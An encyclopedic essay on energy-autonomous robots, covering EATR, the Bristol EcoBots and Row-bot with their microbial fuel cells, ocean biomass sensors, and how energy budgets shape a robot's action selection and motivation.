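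EATR is best known for the headlines that followed Cyclone's announcement of its progress, such as "Dawn of the corpse-eating robots?". *Company Says No 'Flesh-Eating' Ground Drones* (2009) quotes that headline along with the company's denial. Cyclone's chief executive, Harry Schoell, said he understood public concern about robots feeding on people, "but that is not our mission". The companies' statement, carried in The Auto Channel's *Cyclone Power Technologies Responds to Rumors about "Flesh Eating" Military Robot* (2009), called the robot "strictly vegetarian". Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* still described it as a proposed machine.

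The denial was right about the project because the designers meant the robot to look for and pick up only plants. The engine could burn other things, and Finkelstein's slides list chicken fat among its possible fuels. People had earlier written to Wilkinson, worried that his robots would develop a taste for meat, although his robot ran on sugar.

### Fuel that needs no digesting

In 2020 James Pikul's group at the University of Pennsylvania demonstrated a vehicle that took its energy from metal surfaces. It works like a battery that uses the metal as one electrode. The vehicle carries the other electrode, which is exposed to air, and drags a pad of wet gel over the metal. As the metal oxidises, it releases electrons, which flow through the motor to the air electrode, where they react with oxygen.

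Scavenging metal avoids the slow step that caused SlugBot to fail. A gram of aluminium can release about 10,700 coulombs of charge, or 10.7 kJ of electricity at one volt, while a gram of slug at the bench efficiency gives 0.29 kJ. But a metal scavenger can only feed where there is bare metal, and nearly all metallic aluminium comes from smelters, which use around 50 kJ of electricity per gram. A robot living on scrap would find its own meals but use energy that people had already supplied, much as the Beast did at its wall sockets.

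Most engineers who want a robot to last in the field try to reduce its energy use. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) discusses long environmental missions in terms of getting the most from a battery or solar panel. One example is a drone that cuts its power use by 50 to 85 percent by perching on walls and ceilings. Very small robots need so little energy to move that the computing needed to steer takes up a significant share of what they use, so a forager of that size would need enough energy to recognise its food as well as reach it.

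The sea may suit foraging better than a wheat field. DARPA's BioLogical Undersea Energy programme aims to power ocean sensors with marine biomass, including plankton and dissolved organic matter. A sensor that stays in one place can let the current deliver its fuel, which saves most of the energy it would use for searching and carrying. However, it may have to pump and filter a lot of water to collect enough.

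A swimming robot could combine feeding with travel. *Towards Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots* (2016) uses the salp as its model, a soft, barrel-shaped sea animal that pumps water through its body. The same stroke pushes the salp forward and brings in the plankton it filters out, so it spends energy once for both. A robot built this way would still have to turn its catch into electricity on board, without a fermenter on shore.

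## Digesting food on board with microbial fuel cells

According to The Engineer, the Bristol team kept working on robots that feed themselves after SlugBot because one member read a paper about microbial fuel cells. These cells offered a way to digest food on the robot itself, without a stationary fermenter. The idea was old, since Michael Cresse Potter had drawn a current from *E. coli* around 1910.

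Between 2002 and 2010 the team built three robots that ran on these cells: EcoBot-I, EcoBot-II and EcoBot-III. The engineers call the on-board system an "artificial metabolism", although perhaps only the bacteria metabolise.

### From food to current

Bacteria get energy from food by removing electrons from it and passing them to another substance. They use oxygen for this when they can, because it yields the most energy. A microbial fuel cell keeps oxygen away from the bacteria and gives them an electrode instead.

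The cell has two compartments with a membrane between them. The bacteria live in liquid in one compartment, around an electrode known as the anode. As they break food down, they release carbon dioxide, electrons and protons (hydrogen ions). For the sugar glucose, complete breakdown is

C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6 H₂O → 6 CO₂ + 24 H⁺ + 24 e⁻

The protons cross the membrane. The electrons cannot, so they flow through a wire to the other electrode, the cathode, and can do work on the way. At the cathode, electrons and protons combine with oxygen from the air:

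6 O₂ + 24 H⁺ + 24 e⁻ → 12 H₂O

These two reactions add up to the same overall reaction as burning the sugar. A flame releases all the energy as heat, but the fuel cell sends the electrons through a circuit that can use some of the energy.

The electrons also have to get from the inside of a bacterium to the anode. *E. coli* needs an added chemical for this, such as the dye methylene blue, which enters the bacterium, picks up electrons, releases them at the anode and repeats the cycle. Melhuish and colleagues note that somebody has to prepare such chemicals and add them by hand, and that they degrade after three or four weeks. Some other bacteria make their own electron carrier by turning sulphate into sulphide. *Geobacter sulfurreducens* needs no carrier, because it attaches to the anode in a thin film and passes electrons directly to it. This suits a robot that has to flush out old liquid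 and take in fresh food, because the film stays in place while loose bacteria wash away.

A fuel cell's voltage shows how much energy each electron delivers. Inside a bacterium, a molecule called NADH carries electrons taken from food. Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman put the difference between NADH and oxygen at 1.14 volts in *Artificial Metabolism*. A fuel cell with nothing connected to it reaches about 0.7 volts, and EcoBot-II's cells worked at about 0.35. Each electron that went round the circuit therefore delivered 0.35/1.14, or 31 percent, of the energy it could have released. The bacteria use part of the rest to stay alive, and part becomes heat in the fuel cell. Many electrons never reach the anode, because the bacteria use some of the food to grow.

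### Saving up for a move

EcoBot-II used about 0.06 joules over two or three seconds each time it moved, or roughly 25 milliwatts. Its eight cells supplied only about 0.16 milliwatts on average, so they could not drive the motors directly.

Instead, the cells charged a bank of capacitors, which store electric charge and can release it quickly. A control circuit kept the motors disconnected until the voltage across the capacitors rose to an upper threshold. It then connected them, and the robot moved until the voltage dropped to a lower threshold. The circuit cut the motors off again and the capacitors started to recharge. With capacitance C, an upper threshold V₁ and a lower threshold V₂, each release supplies

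E = ½C(V₁² − V₂²)

The first robot, EcoBot-I, discharged its capacitors from 2.83 to 1.93 volts. Each discharge used 53 percent of the stored energy, and recharging started from what was left. Over the same voltage range, a capacitor bank of about 30 millifarads would supply EcoBot-II's 0.06 joules.

One cell's voltage is too low for this circuit, so the engineers connected eight 0.35-volt cells in series, for a total of 2.8 volts. But the same current has to pass through every cell, so a single weak cell limits the other seven.

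The Bristol engineers call this alternation of waiting and acting pulsed behaviour. Their first two robots sat idle while they charged, but a more capable robot could decide what to save energy for.

### EcoBot-I and its bottled chemicals

EcoBot-I was a disc 22 cm across that weighed 960 grams and steered towards a light. It had eight fuel cells, in which *E. coli* fed on refined sugar, with methylene blue as the electron shuttle. According to the University of the West of England's *EcoBot I*, the robot alternately charged for about 30 seconds and moved for two, covering 80 cm in 20 minutes. Wilkinson's train, Gastronome, had taken 18 hours to charge. EcoBot-I had no battery that could have held charge left over from the mains.

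However, EcoBot-I used up more than food. Its cathodes sat in a solution of ferricyanide, a chemical that accepts electrons much more readily than oxygen from the air. Each ferricyanide ion can take only one electron, so the solution needs replacing once most of the ions have reacted. In effect, the robot was half fuel cell and half battery. Ieropoulos and colleagues report an energy output of about 37 joules and an efficiency of around 1.56 percent, but sugar alone could not have supplied that energy once the ferricyanide ran out.

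Nor could it get rid of waste, and The Engineer reports that it eventually poisoned itself with its own by-products.

### EcoBot-II's diet

For the next robot, the team replaced *E. coli* with a mixture of bacteria from a sewage works. Some species in the mixture can live on what others excrete, so less waste builds up and the robot can digest more kinds of food. The sludge also supplied electron shuttles, so the team did not have to add methylene blue.

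To choose the food, Melhuish and colleagues fed eight refined substances to single fuel cells and measured the power. Chitin, the material of insect and crab shells, produced the most, at 33 microwatts, while starch produced 10. Whole dead flies produced 39 microwatts and prawn shells 43. The cells could digest a housefly without it being broken up first, leaving only fibrous pieces of wing and leg.

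The engineers also changed the cathode. They left one side of each cell open so that the electrode could use oxygen from the air, and folded filter paper into it to hold moisture. In a four-week bench comparison, ferricyanide cells started with about twice the power of the air cells, but after roughly a week they declined while the air cells improved.

EcoBot-II then ran 50 cm towards a pair of halogen lamps on each of three foods, and also made longer runs that lasted until it stopped. The waits in this table come from dividing the time by the number of moves:

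| Run | Energy in the food | Moves | Time | Average wait | Energy delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm on sugar | 3,400 J | 38 | 15.3 hours | 24 minutes | 2.43 J |
| 50 cm on rotten peach | 330 J | 38 | 7.7 hours | 12 minutes | 2.43 J |
| 50 cm on flies | 676 J | 42 | 6.2 hours | 9 minutes | 2.67 J |
| 50 cm on flies, ferricyanide cathodes | 701 J | 40 | 2.2 hours | 3 minutes | 2.55 J |
| Long run on flies | 701 J | 150 | 264 hours | 106 minutes | 9.5 J |
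| Long run on flies, cathodes wetted with ferricyanide | 701 J | 296 | 45 hours | 9 minutes | 18.5 J |

The sugar held five times as much energy as the flies, yet the robot took two and a half times as long to cover the same distance on sugar. How well a food powers a robot therefore depends less on how much energy it contains than on how fast the robot's particular bacteria can break it down and pass the electrons on.

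The last two rows show that digestion was only one of the bottlenecks. With the same amount of food, wetting the open cathodes with ferricyanide gave nearly twice the energy in about a sixth of the time. The bacteria could evidently release electrons faster than the air cathodes could accept them. Relying on air made EcoBot-II a good deal slower, but its oxygen supply never has to be restocked.

### What eight flies paid for

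To find out how much energy a fly contains, the team dried some houseflies and burned them in a calorimeter, a device that measures the heat given off. Half a gram released 10.96 kJ. One dried fly weighs about 0.004 grams, so it holds

21.92 kJ/g × 0.004 g = 87.68 J

Eight flies hold 701 J. In the long run the robot received 9.5 J over 264 hours, so

9.5 J / 701 J = 1.35 percent

The 9.5 J averages 10 microwatts for the whole robot over 264 hours, and 0.063 J per move over 150 moves. All the other runs in the table give nearly the same energy per move, as expected if the capacitors always discharged between the same two thresholds.

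EcoBot-II moved much less often than the published accounts suggest. Melhuish and colleagues write that it repeated its cycle about every 14 minutes for 12 days, but it made 150 moves in 264 hours, or one every 106 minutes. At one move every 14 minutes, it would have made about 1,130 moves and, at the stated 2 cm per move, travelled more than 22 metres instead of the two metres it covered.

In a companion paper, Ieropoulos and colleagues give the 14-minute figure as the average time between moves in the 50 cm runs on flies, which took about six hours. That doesn't quite match the table, which gives one move every nine minutes for the same runs. The robot probably moved often while its food was fresh and then slowed down. If the long run began like the short ones, with 42 moves in the first six hours, the other 108 moves came nearly two and a half hours apart on average.

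The robot's 1.35 percent is also far below the 15.9 percent that similar cells reached on the bench. This could be partly because each bench cell worked alone through a fixed resistor, while the robot's cells depended on one another in series and had to charge capacitors. The robot's figure may also count only the energy the capacitors released and leave out what the cells produced while the voltage was too low to trigger a move. Ieropoulos and colleagues thought that different charging times could improve performance tenfold, because sludge cells store sulphide while they rest and deliver a stronger burst afterwards, but they did not try this on EcoBot-II.

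Some of the 9.5 J may not have come from flies. Before feeding the cells, the team ran each one down through a 2,700-ohm resistor to use up food left in the sludge. They stopped when the current fell to 35 microamps because starving the cells further could have killed the bacteria. At that current, each cell produced about 3 microwatts and all eight produced about 26, more than the robot averaged over its eleven days. That output would have faded as the leftover food ran out, so the flies probably supplied most of the energy, but measuring their share would require a run with unfed cells.

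### What people did in the EcoBot-II trials

EcoBot-II steered itself, but people did most of its upkeep. The team collected sludge from a treatment plant, grew the bacteria in nutrient broth, filled the cells and put one fly in each. During the long runs, they wetted the cathodes with 3 ml of artificial seawater once a day, usually for the first five days. The cathode has to be moist for protons to reach it, and the water formed there kept it wet only after this initial period. The team also added 10 ml of rainwater a week to the bacteria's side to replace the water the cells lost.

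Eight fresh flies together weigh about 0.16 grams. People gave the robot at least 25 grams of water, counting five doses of seawater and one of rainwater, which is over 150 times the weight of its food. The robot couldn't catch food or remove waste, and nobody fed it again during a run, so it worked only until it had used up one meal.

Ieropoulos and colleagues suggested luring insects into a trap with the scent of pheromones, because such a trap uses no electricity. They also wanted fresh food to flow in and waste to flow out, as happens in an animal. They considered supplying food more urgent than removing waste, since the bacteria can tolerate poor conditions for a long time.

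### EcoBot-III gets a gut

The third robot took about three years to build and weighed 6 kg. *EcoBotIII* (2012) compares its shape to a three-tiered wedding cake. The robot carried 48 smaller fuel cells in two rings of 24 around the outside, so that air could reach them.

EcoBot-III's main advance was its plumbing, which drew liquid food into an artificial stomach, where stirring and enzymes broke it down into a thinner soup. A pump lifted the soup to the upper ring of cells. The overflow fell into the lower ring and then into a trough that led back to the start, so the bacteria had several chances to digest the same food. Solid remains settled in the stomach, and every 24 hours another pump squeezed them along a tube, much as a colon does, into a litter tray. Edwards (2010), in *Self-sustaining robot has an artificial gut (w/ Video)*, quotes Chris Melhuish, the laboratory's director, as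 saying that "diarrhea-bot would be more appropriate" as a name, since the waste was so runny.

The team tested the robot in an enclosed arena called EcoWorld, where it moved along a steel track between supplies of wastewater and tap water. It needed the tap water for its cathodes and to replace water lost to evaporation. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010), in *EcoBot-III*, report that the robot worked for seven days on sewage sludge, some of it pasteurised, before a mechanical failure required human help. According to *The Engineer*, a pump had broken.

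For that week the robot fetched its own food and water, digested the food and got rid of the waste. No earlier EcoBot had done all of this. *Microbial fuel cells*, a 2017 review that Ieropoulos co-wrote, calls it the first self-sustainable robot of this kind. That description is fair for what happened inside the arena, but people had put the food at one end of a track and the water at the other, so the robot never had to search for either. They also kept the arena warm, which generally makes bacteria work faster, and the robot's energy budget does not include the heating.

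A pump failure stopped the robot while its bacteria were still alive. John Greenman, the team's microbiologist, told InnovationNewsDaily that the fuel cells might last 20 or 30 years if somebody kept feeding them, because they have no mechanical parts to break. The article also ran in Scientific American as *Human Waste-Powered Robots May Be Future of Machines*. An earlier sulphate-reducing cell by Habermann and Pommer lends some support to the idea of a long life, since it produced power for five years. But a gut that feeds such cells needs pumps, and EcoBot-III had no way to repair them.

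The robot also had little power to spare. The Engineer gives the maximum sustained output of one cell as "50W", which must be a misprint for 50 microwatts. At that rate, all 48 cells would produce 2.4 milliwatts, or 0.4 milliwatts per kilogram of robot. Even with perfect motors and nothing else to run, that would lift the robot only about 15 cm an hour. During its seven days, the robot did little except collect the food it needed to keep running.

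### The flies that EcoBot-IV was to catch

EcoBot-III had a fly trap on top, baited with pheromones and ultraviolet light, but it was fed sludge during its week-long run. Ieropoulos told The Engineer that he wanted to test fly-catching properly with the next model, EcoBot-IV, by shutting it in an arena with maggots. Once the maggots became flies, the robot would have to catch and digest them, and the team would know how much energy each fly contained. If the robot kept running after it had used up its starting energy, the flies must have been powering it.

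The experiment would have been a much stricter test than EcoBot-II's, and a hard one to pass. A robot that used EcoBot-III's full output of 2.4 milliwatts would need 207 J of electricity a day. At EcoBot-III's efficiency of about 1 percent, that would take 20.7 kJ of food a day, or about 236 flies. A smaller robot that rested most of the time could run on fewer.

Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Bristol BioEnergy Centre* lists EcoBot-IV under 2015 with the subtitle "Miniaturisation and Multiplication", but no result of the maggot experiment seems to have followed. The subtitle refers to the team's plan to get more power by using many small cells instead of a few large ones. Bacteria have to be on or near the electrode to contribute much, and a small cell has more electrode surface per millilitre of liquid.

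*Small scale/large scale MFC stacks for improved power generation* (2016), by Georgios Papacharalampos in Bristol, describes a stack of 24 cells and a circuit that collected more than 90 percent of their energy without having to raise the voltage. Each cell was 6.25 ml, a quarter of the volume of the liquid compartment in EcoBot-II's cells. Papacharalampos then used his findings on a robotic test platform.

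### Row-bot's mouth and stomach

Row-bot, which the same laboratory announced in 2015, was designed to swim in the dirty water it feeds on. According to the University of Bristol's *A row-bot that loves dirty water*, it opens a soft mouth and rows forward until water fills its stomach, a microbial fuel cell. It then closes its mouth and digests. The designers based the rowing on the water boatman, an insect that swims with oar-like legs. They wanted the robot to run indefinitely in remote places.

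Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2016) tested a mouth and stomach of this kind in *Towards Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots*, the study that took the salp as its model. They folded the mouth from a single sheet of flexible plastic that cost less than 50 pence. When it closed, its lips rose above the surface and separated the liquid inside from the water outside. This separation matters for digestion, and it also allows the voltages of several cells to add up. Dirty water conducts, so open cells floating in the same pond would be electrically connected through it.

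The stomach held 25 ml. In tests it produced 10.4 J per meal, about as much as the 10.6 J from an ordinary fuel cell that the team fed with a syringe. But its voltage was too low for the energy to be stored directly, and the electronics that raised the voltage passed on only about 30 percent of the energy, leaving a little under 3 J.

The mouth needed only 0.2 J of mechanical work to open and close, but a small motor used 5.6 J of electricity to do this much work. The servo system that the team used in the feeding tests was worse still and took 345 J to work the mouth and pull the robot through the water. With more efficient motors, the team cut the cost of feeding and moving to 1.81 J. At the time, an average meal had put 2.64 J into storage, so

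2.64 J − 1.81 J = 0.83 J

remained for other work. The stomach took about two weeks to use up a meal. In one recorded case it was 16 days, and 0.83 J spread over 16 days is 0.6 microwatts.

This surplus shows that such a robot could in principle generate enough energy to get its next meal, but no robot in the experiment did so. The efficient motors drove a replica without bacteria. The team charged its capacitors beforehand to the level the stomach would have reached, and switched the motors by hand through a circuit with its own power supply. In the feeding tests, the "dirty water" was a laboratory broth of acetate, protein fragments and yeast extract, which people replaced before each meal. Real pond water could easily be less nutritious, and a surplus of less than a joule would not make up for many poor mouthfuls.

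The robot could probably save some energy, though, by staying where it was. Its stomach filled just as well when it only opened and closed its mouth, at least in a tank of fresh broth. Better electronics would help more. If the robot could store 90 percent of what its stomach produced, as Papacharalampos's circuit did with a stack of fuel cells, each meal would provide about 9.4 J. A single stomach's voltage is too low for that, so the robot would need several stomachs in series, each with a mouth that sealed properly.

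### Microbial power in 2025 and 2026

Few robots have followed these. *Recent Applications, Challenges, and Future Prospects of Microbial Fuel Cells*, a review from 2025, counts only three EcoBots in the Bristol series. *Becoming Sustainable, The New Frontier in Soft Robotics* calls demonstrations rare and attributes this to the cells' low power relative to their weight. The review suggests pairing the cells with soft or very light robots, which don't need strong motors. *Bioelectricity harvesting from microorganism*, published in January 2026, finds that very small robots still lack a suitable, long-lasting renewable power source.

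Among the Bristol robots with air cathodes, EcoBot-III sustained the most power per cell, at 50 microwatts. EcoBot-II's larger cells peaked at 150 to 200 microwatts but averaged about 20. Work on robots continues, and Robotics and Automation's *Living Machines* (2026) announced a March talk by Iwona Gajda about "Envirobots" that would clean or inspect polluted places while feeding on the waste. The announcement describes the potential of ceramic fuel cells for such machines but gives no trial results.

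The largest recent effort is part of DARPA's ocean-sensor programme, BioLogical Undersea Energy. Michigan Tech leads a team of 28 people at four universities (Michigan Tech, 2026). Their fuel cells take in any organic matter less than a millimetre across. In a first trial, which began in Chesapeake Bay in November 2025, the cells produced energy for 30 days while fully submerged.

Seawater is a difficult food for these cells because it contains little organic matter and a lot of oxygen. Each time a pump brings in fresh water, the oxygen takes electrons that would have gone to the anode. The power drops sharply, then climbs again as the bacteria use up the oxygen. To address both problems, the team packs the cells with granules of activated carbon, the material in many water filters. The granules collect food from the passing water and give the bacteria a surface on which to form a film. Deep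 inside that film there is no oxygen, even when the water contains some. The granules also store charge, which the team hopes to release during pumping to offset the drops in power. Using too many granules was harmful because they soaked up the food and left the bacteria with nothing to eat.

Jennifer Becker, who leads the fuel cell design, points out that the bacteria need much of the energy to grow, so people can harvest only what is left over. Better engineering cannot remove this limit, because if the circuit took all the energy, the bacteria would die and the current would stop.

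Feeding the cells also takes power. The team had hoped that tides would push water through them, but found pumps more reliable. The engineers now measure how much power the system uses as well as how much it makes, and they redesigned it to use less. Michigan Tech gives no figure for either, so the 30-day trial shows that the cells can keep working in the sea but not that they produce more power than their pumps use. Four redesigned units later went into Galveston Bay in Texas for a short test, where three produced power very well and one behaved differently. The team planned to test ten cells in Chesapeake Bay for a month from mid-May 2026 and use the data to estimate how they would perform over a year.

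These power supplies still need a lot of human help. The researchers culture bacteria native to each bay and put them into the cells, because waiting for the right species to settle there on their own would take too long. They protect the casing against corrosion with pieces of metal that corrode first, which somebody would eventually have to replace. A complete unit weighs more than 500 pounds, which is acceptable for a sensor that stays in one place but would be heavy for a robot to carry.

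## How an energy budget shapes behaviour

EcoBot-II spent most of its eleven days waiting for its capacitors to fill. Melhuish and colleagues treat this waiting as a behaviour, which a robot powered by raw food has to weigh against moving, sensing and foraging. Designers usually assume that a robot can act as soon as its controller selects an action, but a robot that must wait for energy cannot always do so. The University of the West of England's *Energy Autonomy* therefore predicts a "paradigm shift" in action selection, the part of a controller that determines what the robot does next.

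### Waiting as a choice

EcoBot-II had no say in when to wait, but a robot that can do several things has to choose. Consider a hypothetical robot whose fuel cells start out supplying 0.16 milliwatts, or 0.576 joules an hour. A short move costs 0.06 J, as it did for EcoBot-II. Getting the next meal costs 1.81 J, the lowest figure the Bristol group reached for a swimming robot with a mouth. As the bacteria use up the last meal, the power halves every three hours. The robot starts with empty capacitors, and all the energy it can still expect is

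0.576 J/h × 3 h ÷ ln 2 = 2.49 J

If the robot only waits, it will have enough energy to eat after about five and a half hours. It has 2.49 − 1.81 = 0.68 J to spare, enough for 11 short moves, but making all 11 would delay the meal until about 20 hours after the start. A twelfth move would use no more energy than the eleventh and cause no immediate problem, but the robot could never eat again. It would still have enough power for occasional moves for many hours.

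EcoBot-II's rule of moving whenever the capacitors hold enough energy for one move would starve this robot, because it would never save more than 0.06 J. But real capacitors leak, so a robot that saved would lose some charge while it waited and would have enough energy for fewer than 11 moves.

### Work, find fuel, refuel

McFarland, the animal behaviour specialist who worked with Steels on the robots that competed with lamps, later described a self-sufficient robot's routine as a basic cycle in which the robot works, finds fuel, refuels and goes back to work. He and Emmet Spier set this out in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (1997). As Kiryazov, Lowe and colleagues explain the idea in *From the virtual to the robotic*, a robot must find both energy and work in its surroundings to be self-sufficient and useful. Work counts as a resource because people would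 not keep a robot that only fed itself.

In the two-resource problem, an animal needs food and water from different places, and it gets hungrier while it drinks. It has to switch between them often enough that it doesn't run out of either, but every switch takes time and energy.

McFarland and Spier's solution multiplies two numbers for each resource. The deficit measures how much of the resource the robot lacks, and the cue measures how strongly its surroundings signal that the resource is available. The robot pursues whichever resource has the larger product. With invented numbers between 0 and 1, the rule works like this:

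| Situation | Work (cue × deficit) | Fuel (cue × deficit) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, with a faint smell of food | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | Carries on working |
| A fallen apple comes into view | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | Eats |
| Part of the apple eaten | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | Goes back to work |
| Nearly empty, with no sign of food | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0 × 0.9 = 0 | Carries on working |

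An opportunistic robot can break off its task to eat when it comes across food, even though its energy store is no lower than it was a moment before. Melhuish and colleagues illustrate this with a fallen apple. A robot that seeks food only when its charge falls to a fixed threshold, say 20 percent, would pass the apple at 60 percent and might later have to make a special trip for food.

The last row shows a weakness in the rule, because a starving robot with no food in sight keeps working until it runs out of energy, unless it remembers where food was or has a separate rule that sends it searching. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, add that the rule ignores both the energy used in switching tasks and what will happen later. In the third row, the robot leaves a half-eaten apple as soon as work has the slightly larger product. This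 does no harm if the apple is beside the work, but it wastes a lot of energy if they are far apart.

Kiryazov and colleagues planned to use the rule in a humanoid robot, where it would also set how vigorously the robot moved:

arousal = energy × (cue × deficit for work + cue × deficit for fuel)

High arousal would produce bursts of movement, and low arousal a relaxed pace. Because stored energy multiplies the whole sum, a robot low on energy would slow down even if both needs were urgent. Slowing down would save energy on a long search but could be fatal if the robot had to reach food quickly.

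### When to stop eating

The energy constraint that Egerstedt's group uses determines the latest moment at which a robot can turn back to its charger, but not how long it should stay there. Wawerla and Vaughan show that filling the battery at every visit can be a mistake when the work loses value with delay, although designers generally assume that a robot should do so.

In their model, one second of work earns one unit of reward, multiplied by β for every second that passes before the robot does it. Their simulated robot draws 2 A while driving and 4 A while working, charges at 2 A, and takes 85 seconds to drive between the charger and the work. One second of charging therefore supplies enough charge for half a second of work.

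Suppose the robot has to do only one shift of work, lasting w seconds. An extra second of charging adds half a second at the end of the shift, where work is worth β^w of what it was worth at the start. It also delays the whole shift by a second, which costs 1 − β^w. The robot should leave when the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

0.5 × β^w = 1 − β^w, so β^w = 2/3

With the discount factor Wawerla and Vaughan used, β = 0.9997, work delayed by about 39 minutes is worth half as much, and the best shift lasts about 22.5 minutes. The robot needs 1.6 amp-hours for the shift and the drives there and back. Its battery holds 2.8 amp-hours, so it should leave after charging for 48 minutes, when the battery is 57 percent full.

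If the robot has to recharge repeatedly, time at the charger delays every later shift. By Wawerla and Vaughan's formula, it should charge for about 20 minutes and work for about nine. If it filled the battery each time, it would collect only 55 percent as much reward. In a simulated office, the rewards the robot collected closely matched the predictions.

In some cases, the model also implies that a robot should never go home to recharge. When the robot has just enough charge left for the drive back, it could instead use that charge to work for another 42 seconds and then stop for good. At β = 0.9997, it should go home, because the shifts it could do after recharging are worth about 17 times as much. But suppose the job is a rescue in which work loses half its value every minute. The drive home and back takes 170 seconds, by which time work is worth 14 percent of what it is worth now. Even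 if charging took no time, all the work the robot could ever do after returning would be worth less than half as much as those 42 seconds, so the best policy is to keep working until the battery is empty.

The two robots have the same battery, charger and distance to travel. They differ only in β, which the owner or the market sets. Wawerla and Vaughan remark that the owner wants the most reward and does not care how long the robot lasts, which they regard as a key difference between the purposes of robots and animals.

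*AGI Needs Hunger*, a 2026 position paper, argues that current AI systems have no internal pressure to persist because they lack the metabolic scarcity that all living things face. Wawerla and Vaughan's model counts against the idea that scarcity alone could supply this pressure, because a limited battery makes it difficult for a robot to persist, but whether persisting is worthwhile depends on the robot's goal.

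### Changing the rules

In all these examples the robot's rules stay fixed while its charge rises and falls. In the 1940s the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a system that changes its own rules, which he called ultrastable. It has two feedback loops. In the fast loop, the system acts on its surroundings and responds to the effects, following its present rules. The slow loop acts only when an essential variable leaves its limits. It then replaces the rules with others chosen at random, and keeps doing so until the variable returns to within its limits and stays there.

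In 1948 Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to demonstrate this. It had four connected units, each with a needle that swung as currents from the units changed. If a needle swung too far, a switch stepped to another of 25 settings, which changed how that unit responded to the others. When Ashby reversed a connection and the needles swung out of range, the machine stepped through settings until a combination brought them back.

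A foraging robot could work in the same way. It might head for damp ground because it usually finds food there. If the food moves into the shade in a dry summer, the robot's charge falls, the slow loop changes the steering rule, and the robot eventually tries heading for shade. The change has to begin while the charge is well above the viability limit, because the robot needs energy to try new rules.

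Each attempt also uses energy. If one rule in five would work and the robot has enough charge for ten attempts, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The homeostat could search for as long as it needed because it ran on mains electricity, and a needle out of range did not reduce its supply. A robot low on charge can make only a limited number of attempts, so it benefits greatly from starting the search early or choosing rules better than at random.

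### Robots with simulated fuel cells

Some researchers use a genetic algorithm to find the rules that control a robot. The algorithm scores many random controllers on a task, copies the better ones with small changes and repeats this over many generations. McHale points out that such simulations usually don't penalise robots for using more energy, so the robots that evolve often behave unlike animals, which have to live within an energy budget.

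A group at the University of Skövde in Sweden, working with the Bristol engineers, gave simulated robots an energy budget modelled on the EcoBots (Montebelli, Lowe and colleagues, 2010, *Microbial fuel cell driven behavioral dynamics in robot simulations*). Their fuel cell model was realistic but took very little computing. It had two critical variables, the energy left in the food around the anode and the moisture at the cathode. The robot had to keep both at viable levels through its own behaviour, so it faced a two-resource problem. In the real EcoBot-II trials, people had supplied both the food and the water.

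A genetic algorithm adapted the controllers, and the resulting robots kept themselves going. The levels of the two variables influenced how a robot responded to its surroundings, and its choices between seeking food and seeking water emerged from that, without a written rule. Montebelli and colleagues compared continuous activity with pulsed behaviour, and both were viable. A robot with a weak power supply therefore doesn't always have to stop and start. It may be able to keep going by using energy slowly.

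In another simulation, described in *Embodied anticipation in neurocomputational cognitive architectures for robotic agents*, Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke of the same group gave a simple robot a bodily variable that was not modelled on a fuel cell. The variable was outside the neural network and changed far more slowly than the robot's sensing and movement. A purely reactive controller always gives the same response to the same input, but with the slow variable as one of its inputs, the robot could respond differently to the same scene at different times. If such a variable depends on what the robot has recently done, it can serve as a crude memory.

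*Grounding motivation in energy autonomy* (Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues, 2010) tested what happens when a robot's energy budget changes. The robot had to manage two resources in a three-dimensional simulated world. It had simulated microbial fuel cells and a camera-like sensor that it could direct. Its controller was a variant of a GasNet, an artificial neural network in which units also influence one another through simulated gases that spread slowly.

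Two successful strategies evolved. In both, the robot's activity followed regular cycles, in which Lowe and colleagues identified states resembling motivations. They then changed the fuel cells' constraints without evolving the controllers again. The robots became worse at anticipating what they would need, even when the new constraints were much looser.

One likely reason the robots became less capable when energy was easier to get is that their controllers had come to rely on the timing of the fuel cells. A robot that has evolved to set off for water after a certain period of slow charging will leave at the wrong time if charging is faster. Similarly, a person who has learned to drive a heavy truck may brake badly in a small car.

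Lowe and colleagues conclude that grounding a robot's motivation in its energy supply is critical to adaptivity and cognition. Their result is good evidence that the evolved controllers depended on their particular supply, but weaker evidence that scarcity makes a robot better at anticipating, because almost any evolved controller does worse in conditions it did not evolve in. A fair test would evolve a second population under the looser constraints and compare the best robots from each population.

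### Hunger as an input

In his slides *Mental Robotics*, the Italian cognitive scientist Domenico Parisi describes a robot that has hunger but no energy supply that could run out. It moves among pieces of food and water, and its sensors detect where the nearest of each lies. Its neural network has extra units whose activity stands for either "hunger" or "thirst". A genetic algorithm can evolve connections so that the hunger pattern blocks the input from water and the robot goes to the food. The thirst pattern does the reverse. Parisi was interested in selective attention, and the extra units let one robot respond to the same scene in two ways.

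Later designs have more needs but work on the same principle. In 2025 *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* described an artificial agent, based on desert lizards, that balances temperature against energy, hydration, security and mating. The agent regulated itself more efficiently and stably than a version that could not sense its internal state. Ranking security above the other needs produced a "cautious" agent.

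Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, use Parisi's robot to argue that such signals have meaning only for an observer. They accept that the hunger input helps produce the behaviour. But they say it is metaphorical at best to claim that the robot wants to drink because it is thirsty, since calling an input a motivation does not make it one for the robot.

Froese and Ziemke think that giving a robot a hunger signal repeats a mistake that Hubert Dreyfus, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, criticised in early AI programs. Those programs stored facts about the world that had no relevance of their own. Programmers added more facts to mark which ones were relevant, but these were just as meaningless to the program. In Froese and Ziemke's view, a hunger signal uses a number in place of a sentence and only makes the link between the robot's sensors and motors more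 complicated. Jimenez Rodriguez (2023) likewise writes that robots have no natural needs, and so nothing intrinsic to ground their motivation.

A small change to Parisi's robot shows why the objection is strong. Someone could connect the hunger units to a clock, so that the robot was "hungry" on the hour and "thirsty" on the half-hour. It would still go to food when "hungry" and to water when "thirsty", but missing a meal would not harm it.

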